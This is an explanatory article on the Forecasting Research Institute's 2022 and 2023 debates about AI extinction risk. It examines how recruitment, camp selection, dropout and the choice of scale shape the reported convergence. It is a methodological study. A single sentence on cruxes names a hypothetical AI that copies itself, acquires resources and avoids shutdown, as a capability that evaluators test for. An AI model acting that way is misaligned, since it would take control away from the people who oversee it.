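# Who takes part in structured debates about AI risk, and how recruitment, grouping and dropout shape the results

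## What are these exercises, and why does it matter who takes part?

Structured debates about AI risk are research exercises in which people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe estimate that chance, argue with one another under an organiser's rules, and then estimate it again. The catastrophe is usually human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and the deadline is usually 2100. A participant might estimate 2% in April, spend some weeks reading the other side's case and answering it in a forum and on video calls, and estimate 3% in June. The organisers compare the two estimates and study the written reasons behind them.

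The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the two main exercises of this kind. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and skilled generalists discussed AI alongside other threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. A smaller exercise in 2023 covered AI alone and brought together two groups that FRI chose because their estimates of AI risk were far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that these groups also ended with estimates close to their original ones.

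Such a result could mean that arguments about AI risk persuade hardly anyone. It could also mean that the organisers gathered people who were unlikely to be persuaded, and that other people would have responded differently.

### Why organisers study the disagreement itself

Researchers normally judge a forecaster by comparing forecasts with outcomes, commonly using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. Someone who gave his fall a 40% chance scores 0.40², or 0.16, if he stays, and 0.60², or 0.36, if he falls. (A fuller version of the rule adds the same amount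 for the opposite outcome, which doubles both scores but doesn't change how forecasters rank.) A single score is little evidence of skill, but researchers can distinguish skill from luck by averaging scores over hundreds of questions.

A forecast of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked this way. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. If it doesn't, the forecast can't be scored until the end of the century, and then only on a single question. A forecaster who said 1% will then score better than one who said 20%, but even if the true chance was 20%, there would be no catastrophe four times out of five.

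The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can score the short-term questions it asked at the same time. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers questions that resolved by mid-2025 and reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so it gives no reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts to the other's. Another difficulty is that researchers do not know how to elicit very small probabilities well, as Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, concedes in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He explains that most of the evidence on forecasting methods comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

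Karger argues that the numbers are still worth collecting because policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts of these risks, and published estimates give them something to disagree with. He compares the estimates to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison holds only in part, because inflation forecasters can check their predictions against new figures every month. Forecasts of these risks can't be checked that way, so organisers study what they can observe now, including how much people disagree, what reasons they give, and whether exchanging reasons brings their views closer.

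### Superforecasters, domain experts and camps

A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, so IARPA could check the answers. The Good Judgment Project won every year with forecasts from thousands of volunteers. At the end of each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and grouped them into elite teams.

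The skill of that 2% looks real. If they had only been lucky, their results would have slid back toward the average the following year, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* followed them across two year-to-year transitions and hundreds of questions, and reports no such decline. These results cover only short horizons, however. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on this sort of forecasting concerns the next zero to two years, and that nobody yet knows how far accuracy declines over many decades.

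Superforecasters are also the top 2% of a particular pool, people who volunteered to make forecasts for a research project. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that 83% of the volunteers were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training, with an average age of forty. The project's record does not show how the top 2% of a different pool would think about AI.

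A domain expert is someone organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject, judged by publications or work history rather than by a scored track record. The subject can be broad. FRI's experts in 2022 included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks who study threats to humanity, so a reader who takes "expert" to mean "AI researcher" will misread the results.

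Organisers sort participants into opposing camps. They can sort by credentials, as in 2022, when superforecasters were on one side and experts on the other. They can also sort by people's existing estimates of AI risk, as in 2023, when FRI called the low camp "skeptics" and the high camp "concerned". Sorting by estimate creates a wide gap between the camps at the start, so that gap doesn't show how common either view is.

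### Adversarial collaboration

FRI called its 2023 exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to locate or settle their disagreement. The term comes from Daniel Kahneman, who traced the idea in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, over a visual effect they were studying together. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came in as he predicted, within minutes she would find a reason why it fitted her view. When they swapped roles, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seemed so much cleverer at explaining an unwelcome result than at predicting it.

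A later dispute between Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig produced a written procedure. They disagreed about why people often judge a fictional woman named Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Mellers, who later helped run the Good Judgment Project, was the arbiter. Under the protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), both sides agree on a test and say beforehand which results would change their minds, at least somewhat. The arbiter records those predictions and controls the data. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more. The three believed the method was new, but within months their *Erratum* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) credited Gary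 Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with a similar collaboration in 1988.

Kahneman and Hertwig did not end up agreeing, but they did not count this as failure, because they wanted surprising results and testable hypotheses. Kahneman said in his lecture that one should expect even successful collaborations to change few minds. By that standard, the reluctance of FRI's participants to change their minds is unsurprising, and it may have little to do with how FRI recruited them. But Kahneman was generalising from scientists who had their own theories to defend, and people with no public stake in AI risk might change their minds more easily.

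Tetlock, an author of both FRI studies, has also examined the method itself. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) wrote to 87 people from 18 collaborations, and 29 replied. They rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied, so the favourable picture comes entirely from people who had finished one or nearly finished, a limit the three acknowledge.

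Recruitment matters far more in FRI's version than in Kahneman's. In the usual scientific form, the adversaries design a study and other people supply the data. Kahneman and Hertwig argued over questionnaires that American undergraduates filled in. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested rival theories about political ideology on 6,181 people. Different scientists might have collected much the same data in those studies. In a debate about AI risk, the adversaries' own estimates are the data, so recruiting different adversaries changes the data.

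No experiment can settle what will happen by 2100, so the participants look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's estimate of the risk. FRI wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and it ranked them by how far the answer would move people on average, given how likely each answer is. This differs from a common use of "crux" to mean any event that would be alarming if it happened. Suppose a person puts the risk at 1%. Event A would raise this to 50%, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. Event B would raise it only to 2%, but has a 30% chance. B is the better crux because it moves the estimate by about 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.1 for A. Both averages include the small drop in the estimate if the event doesn't occur.

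A crux depends on people's predictions of how they would react to news. Kahneman and Treisman agreed in advance on what would count against their views, and Kahneman's experience is a reason to treat such predictions with some caution.

### Measuring movement

Studies of this kind usually describe a camp by its median, the middle estimate when all are ranked by size. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 30%, the median is 0.2%, while the average is above 6% because of one person. Outliers like this have little effect on the median, but the median can also stay the same when people on either side of it change their minds.

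Percentage points are an awkward unit for small risks. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but is invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100. Log-odds make such changes easier to see. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens, p, divided by the probability that it doesn't, 1 − p. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
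|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

On the log-odds scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% is a step of 0.69, about the same as going from 10% to 18%. The Good Judgment Project also used log-odds when it combined many forecasts into one.

Convergence means that the gap between the camps' estimates narrows between the start and the end of an exercise. Whether it narrows can depend on the scale. Suppose the low camp goes from 1% to 0.5% while the high camp goes from 20% to 15%. The gap shrinks from 19 to 14.5 percentage points, but in log-odds it grows from 3.21 to 3.56, because the low camp has halved its estimate while the high camp has cut its estimate by only a quarter. Both descriptions are correct. Percentage points are more useful for measuring how much expected harm is in dispute, and log-odds for measuring how strongly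 each side has revised its view of the evidence.

### Beliefs, persuasion and other people

Three claims that need different evidence are easy to confuse. One is about what the participants believe, and it requires only that the question was clear and that people answered honestly.

It is harder to establish whether the exchange changed participants' minds. Doing so requires estimates from before and after, but people also read the news, and some of FRI's participants in 2023 attributed their revised figures to events outside the project. A change in estimates is therefore weak evidence of persuasion, and estimates can also stay the same because two influences cancelled out. A comparison group that spent the same weeks without the debate would help to separate its effect from that of outside events.

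Whether the same would hold for other AI researchers, officials or the public depends on how the participants were recruited. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 are sure the danger is slight and put it at 0.5%, and another 100 are equally sure it is grave and put it at 30%. The other 800 have given it little thought. They say 5%, but a month of good argument would move them to 2% or 10%. An organiser who wants a lively debate recruits ten people from each of the two confident groups. A month later, the group medians are still 0.5% and 30%, although the same debate would have changed most of the field's estimates.

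Every figure in the organiser's write-up is correct for those twenty people, who did not change their views. But a newspaper that reported "AI researchers split into two immovable camps" would be wrong about four researchers in five. A larger sample from the same places would not fix the error. With all two hundred people from the two ends, the organiser would get the same medians and feel more confident in them.

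Selection could also have the opposite effect and bring in people who change their minds more easily than most. Mellers, Tetlock and their co-authors found that the better forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were readier to change their minds in response to new evidence, and that how often people updated was the strongest single behavioural predictor of their accuracy. If superforecasters keep that habit in a debate about AI, it is more informative when they don't change their minds than when an ordinary group doesn't. But the habit may not carry over, because they built their record on questions that were scored within months, and they will get no such feedback on the question about 2100.

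## Who took part in the 2022 tournament, and what did it find?

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats were to kill a tenth of humanity or to wipe it out, and tried to persuade one another. Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) is FRI's full account of the tournament.

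Eighty of the participants were experts and 89 were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which introduces a series of web posts, reverses these figures, and at least one post in the series repeats the mistake. The full account gives the number of experts in each of five fields, and these add up to 80, so 89 must be the number of superforecasters.

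Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, a book with a table of his personal estimates, including a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many people cited these figures, although they were one man's forecasts about several fields. He and Tetlock couldn't find a systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks.

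### The four stages

In the first stage, participants gave their estimates in private. In the second, FRI put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from every field, so a nuclear specialist could end up discussing AI with a climate scientist. Superforecasters and experts first met in the third stage, when FRI merged these teams into mixed ones. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. The tournament lasted about four months, but the two groups debated each other only in the later part. One participant remembered working for months before that exchange began.

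Everyone had to estimate the chance of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and some people answered all 45. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words on AI and other subjects. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, counted 59 questions in all. He recalled that the organisers asked each person to work on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more.

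### What FRI rewarded

For questions that would resolve soon, FRI set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. The bonuses were based on a proper scoring rule, a formula (such as the Brier score) under which people can expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Participants also voted for the teammates who wrote the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI gave the winners cash prizes.

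Bonuses for accuracy do little to motivate forecasts about 2100, because few people will think harder today for a small payment at the end of the century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For the long-run questions, FRI therefore also rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

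Suppose a participant puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and expects the superforecasters to say 1% and the AI experts to say 4%. She reports all three numbers. FRI pays her according to how close the 1% and the 4% come to the two groups' real answers, which she can't see, and pays her nothing for the 5%.

Karger and his co-authors had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people who got no reward. That is encouraging, but the test covered only short-run questions. The method also depends on choosing a sensible group to predict. Karger gives a random person in New York as an example of a bad choice. Someone guessing that person's view of a complicated question might write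 50%, whatever they believed themselves.

FRI mainly reports participants' personal estimates, for which it paid nothing, so it's slightly misleading to describe the tournament's long-run figures as incentivised forecasts, as some summaries do. Participants had a financial reason to think carefully about what others would say, and perhaps that improved their own estimates too, but they could have written any personal estimate without losing money.

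### How FRI found the experts

Tetlock's team started with a short online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which outlined a plan to put specialists in teams with superforecasters and asked only for an email address. A fuller public call followed on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.

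The organizers invited people who had studied threats to humanity, formally or informally, and who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They encouraged people who were unsure of their qualifications to apply anyway. Pay would range from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who did the minimum would work 36 to 48 hours, so the lowest payment came to about $42 to $56 an hour. That is decent pay for a graduate student, but probably not enough to attract a senior researcher at an AI company who had no other reason to join.

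The organisers supported the call with endorsements from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the research on AI risk. Both endorsements would have meant more to people inside the movement than outside it. But FRI also recruited more widely, writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and research labs in universities and companies. It advertised on blogs and Twitter and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on.

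About 500 people applied, by Karger's count. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history. Disagreements went to a group discussion and then to a third rater, who decided. FRI offered places to the applicants with the most expertise and tried to match the mix of fields to the mix of questions, so AI, which had the most questions, got the most experts. The final 80 were 32 experts on AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

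In FRI's survey of the participants, 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If everyone answered, that is about 34 experts and 8 superforecasters. Attending a meetup doesn't make someone a committed effective altruist, but a gap this large means that the groups differed in their social circles as well as in their knowledge. Any comparison between the experts and the superforecasters is therefore partly a comparison between groups with different amounts of contact with EA.

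In the survey, 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours (about five weeks of full-time work) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts' limited experience isn't necessarily a fault in the selection, because a researcher who builds AI systems all year may know a great deal about them without ever working on existential risk. But the "experts" included both people who had thought for years about how AI could cause a catastrophe and people for whom the question was fairly new.

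FRI acknowledges in an appendix that the people who signed up do not represent the experts in each field. Karger called them "in many ways a convenience sample", meaning suitable people who were available and willing. He said that the group leaned towards effective altruism and was perhaps younger than most people would expect of experts. If he ran the tournament again, he would like to start from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 people, invite a sample of them, and report how those who took part compared with the rest. He said that the AI Impacts surveys start from a better-defined group, people who have published computer science papers.

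The screening couldn't correct for who chose to apply. Using two raters and a tie-breaker can make it more likely that a person classed as a nuclear expert really is one, but the raters can only choose among applicants. Nobody knows how the nuclear experts who didn't apply would have answered.

### Who counted as a superforecaster

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could find superforecasters more easily, because Tetlock's earlier research had already identified them. FRI contacted many of them personally and posted an invitation on a forum they use. Karger described them as people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, which is the usual criterion, and FRI used much the same description in its later study of the tournament's accuracy.

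Some participants doubted that this was true of everyone in the group. After FRI published the results, one commented online that, as far as they understood, FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, although they weren't one. They added that a member of their group had ruled out human extinction unless God decided to end the world, and that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. Another participant had seen someone give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. They had also seen someone else estimate that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A third had the impression that FRI had not been very strict in selecting superforecasters.

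These are anecdotes from a handful of people, each of whom saw only a small part of the tournament. They don't all bear on the same point, since a real superforecaster can give a careless answer late in a long list of questions. The participant who denied being a superforecaster may have been wrong about the classification. FRI screened applicants from the public call for places as experts, so someone who came in that way without a forecasting record should have ended up in the expert group. The complaint would then be about how FRI chose its experts. McCluskey, who had a complaint of that kind, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he dealt with, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did.

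Rodriguez asked Karger about several criticisms of the tournament, but not the one about superforecasters. When Karger described the group, he was therefore stating the rule, not answering the people who thought FRI had broken it. FRI could settle the matter by publishing how many of the 89 held the title from the Good Judgment Project and how many, if any, had qualified in some other way.

A few misclassified people would hardly have changed the headline figures. If all 89 superforecasters answered a question, their median is the 45th answer, ranked from lowest to highest. If five of them had no forecasting record and gave the five lowest answers, removing them would move the median to between the 47th and 48th of the original answers. A shift that small is very unlikely to bring the superforecasters' typical estimate to the experts' level. Misclassifying many more people would be more serious,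 because the group's forecasting record is the main reason to pay special attention to it.

### What the two groups estimated

FRI spent about six months defining its questions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median end-of-tournament estimates for 2100.

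| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

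In the rows about AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that threat. The 3% for AI is the median estimate of at most 32 people, and the 0.55% for nuclear war is the median estimate of at most 12. The figures for extinction from any cause cover experts from all fields and are easy to confuse with the AI figures. At one point in his interview, Karger himself gave the any-cause figures, 6% and 1%, as the estimates for AI.

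The two groups agreed about natural causes, where the geological record shows roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Karger concluded that the experts weren't simply inclined to give higher numbers for everything. That seems right, but both groups could start from the same historical data on natural causes, so the experts could still have been generally more pessimistic wherever such data were missing. FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others. This could reflect general pessimism, or a reasoned belief that the threats are connected, for example because AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

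The groups' forecasts of AI progress were closer than their estimates of the danger. FRI defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities. The experts expected one by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%.

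FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Although the two groups disagreed about the risk, both gave the largest share to AI.

Karger and colleagues also examined how well people predicted one another's answers, and found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. The 20% of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Their skill at this doesn't by itself make 0.088% the better estimate, because someone who already thinks like a typical superforecaster will find it easier to guess what superforecasters say, and can score well without knowing more about AI.

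FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%, between those of the experts and the superforecasters. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5%, close to that of the experts. When FRI showed them the odds of some rare events and asked again, their median for AI fell to one in 30 million.

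Part of that fall came from the examples. In a follow-up, FRI removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. As of 2024, FRI hadn't tried the same test on superforecasters or experts, who probably have firmer views and more practice with probabilities. But if a change of wording can reduce the public's estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand, neither 3% nor 0.38% is very reliable as an exact figure. The difference between the two is more informative, since both groups answered the same question in the same format.

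### How far the estimates moved

At the start of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but by about 18% in log-odds, from 2.54 to 2.09. Karger, who was thinking mainly of ratios, said the gap was roughly tenfold at both the start and the end.

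Both groups became less worried. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' position, so the gap narrowed only because the experts' estimates fell further. If this was persuasion, only the experts were persuaded, and their case for a high risk had no visible effect on the typical superforecaster.

Something other than persuasion may have changed the experts' forecasts. Karger mentioned that news about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured them, and FRI had no comparison group to test this. The change is statistically significant at the 5% level if every forecast counts as independent, but the participants had spent weeks on teams reading one another's reasons. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out, so the later medians cover a slightly different group of people from the earlier ones. Karger put little weight on the result and concluded that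 persuasion was "largely a wash".

He saw similar narrowing for extinction from AI by 2050 and for extinction from any cause. On the 45 shorter-run questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for FRI to measure convergence from start to finish. He considered this a design flaw. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether the two groups could have persuaded each other about the near future of AI while still disagreeing about 2100.

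Participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, when GPT-4 was also available, FRI asked a few of them whether they wanted to change their estimates, and most did not.

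## What happens when people are recruited for their prior estimates?

After the 2022 tournament, commenters argued that the two sides might have failed to agree because they hadn't debated enough, or because nobody had put the case for AI risk well. FRI responded with an adversarial collaboration between 22 people, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. FRI chose them for their existing estimates of AI risk, which affects what the results can show.

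### How FRI chose the two camps

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, all came from the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and had impressed FRI's staff or other participants by reasoning well and being good to work with.

FRI wanted the concerned camp to consist of 11 people who would put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. It had no earlier estimates from them, so it relied on what it expected them to say. It started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. Several of the people it chose also had strong public forecasting records.

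Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI asked Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism community for names partly because critics doubted that the tournament's experts were the best people to argue for AI risk. That was a sensible response, since it shows very little if skeptics are unmoved by people who argue the case poorly. But it gave the funder a large role. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended members of one camp, suggested reading for the other, and supplied a speaker for one of three question-and-answer sessions. There is no sign that this biased the result in the funder's favour, as the skeptics hardly changed their views. A more likely problem is that people recommended through the same professional circles tend to share their reasons as well as their conclusions, so 11 of them may amount to fewer than 11 independent opinions.

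FRI also broadened its question from extinction, which it had asked about in 2022, to existential catastrophe. The new term also covered a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The skeptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The two camps then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Staff and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these cruxes, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. In total, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

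### How far the estimates moved

The table shows each camp's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Camp | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

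The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so saying they became more worried would be misleading. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another skeptic's final estimate was higher than their first only because the first contained a typing error.

The concerned camp moved more clearly, with six of its 11 members lowering their estimates and none raising theirs. However, three of the six said they did so because governments or the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had come to think that AI might take control without causing a catastrophe as FRI defined it. The sixth gave no reason. So the debate was the main cause for at most three people, and they could have changed their minds without it.

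The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or by about 20%. In log-odds it fell from 5.81 to 5.34, or by about 8%, so most of the disagreement remained on either scale. In percentage points, nearly all of the change came from the concerned camp, because the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 points, from 0.10% to 0.12%. But that is a relative increase of a fifth, and in log-odds it accounts for 0.18 of the total narrowing of 0.47.

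The cruxes didn't offer much hope of closing the gap between the two groups by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Karger said the skeptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, although it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

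FRI's choice of skeptics helps explain why the expected movement was so small. As Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, someone who says 0.1% can't coherently expect to move far. Suppose an oracle could tell that person whether the catastrophe will happen. By their own estimate, there is a 99.9% chance that they drop by 0.1 points and a 0.1% chance that they jump by 99.9 points, for an average movement of 0.2 points. For someone who starts at 25%, the same calculation gives 37.5 points. No crux can be more informative than the oracle, so recruiting people with estimates near zero limited how far any question could be expected to move them in percentage points.

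### Why the camps agreed more about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10, each caused by AI or its misuse. The skeptics' median forecasts implied a 30% chance of at least one of these outcomes in the next thousand years, and the concerned group's implied 40%.

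| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 0.12% | 20% | 5.34 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 3.84 |
| Any of the broader set, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 1.88 |
| Any of the broader set, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.44 |

FRI presents this as evidence that the camps disagree largely about timing. Timing is part of the disagreement, because the concerned expected most of the danger before 2100 while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. But about 70% of the narrowing in log-odds appears when the question is widened to the broader set of outcomes, with the deadline still at 2100. Some of the added outcomes worried the skeptics at least as much as the concerned. For example, the skeptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in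 well-being by 2100, and the concerned gave 2%. So the 30% and 40% don't show that the camps agreed about eventual extinction.

Even on this question, the two groups only partly agreed. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes for a thousand years, and at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower figure.

In 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on this work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and six others. The abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page describes two studies in which FRI rewarded participants for trying to see the other side's point of view and for sharing their best arguments. Neither group changed its long-term estimates. The groups again differed less over longer forecast periods, and both put the risk of extremely bad outcomes by 2500 and beyond at 30% to 40%.

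A second study makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one group of 22 people or one spring. But the abstract describes the participants in both studies as subject-matter experts and expert forecasters with opposing views, so the second study doesn't show what happens when people join without already disagreeing. The article calls for research on other samples of experts.

### How the choice of people sets the gap

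Karger said that FRI's recruitment had widened the starting gap, or "accentuated that disagreement". At the end of the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters were 2.09 apart in log-odds on extinction from AI. The 2023 camps started 5.81 apart on existential catastrophe. The questions weren't identical, but the wider gap came mainly from choosing different people and doesn't mean that the field had become more divided in five months.

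An invented example shows how much the organisers' rule matters. In it, the answers from a large field form a bell curve in log-odds, centred on −4, or about 1.8%. People's settled beliefs vary around that centre with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 2. Each answer also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, because people are sometimes hurried or gloomy. The table shows the camps an organiser would get from this field under three rules.

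| Rule for choosing the camps | Low camp's median | High camp's median | Gap in log-odds | Share of the field left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide everyone at the middle | 0.40% | 7.6% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Below 1% and above 10% | 0.27% | 23% | 4.7 | 39% |
| Below 0.5% and above 20% | 0.16% | 37% | 5.9 | 60% |

The gap almost doubles across the rows even though everyone's opinion stays the same. A reader who sees only the two medians in the last row can't tell that most of the field lies between the camps.

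FRI's rules left out some people with typical estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction and the median member of the public gave 2%. Both figures were too high for the skeptic group and probably too low for the concerned group. The median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would have qualified as a skeptic, but the skeptics FRI chose gave a median of only 0.10%, even though their question covered more than extinction.

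The people left out may also be easier to persuade, like the 800 researchers in the earlier example who had given AI risk little thought. FRI's other criteria may have favoured settled views too. It wanted skeptics who had explained their forecasts well and concerned participants who could present their side clearly, and people practised at defending a position have often held it for some time.

The evidence that extreme views are harder to change is fairly weak. In two studies of American political attitudes, Bowes and colleagues found that people with more extreme views tended to revise their beliefs less in response to evidence, but the effect was very small and not entirely consistent. They also warned against broad claims about ideology and belief updating. Political attitudes are also a poor guide to estimates of AI risk, and FRI looked for collaborative people, which should have favoured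 those willing to listen. The concerned participant who began with an extreme estimate of 60% lowered it to 30%.

Selection also affects the skeptics' result. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum, argued that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records. The reader also thought that the concerned had more reason to be biased, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake.

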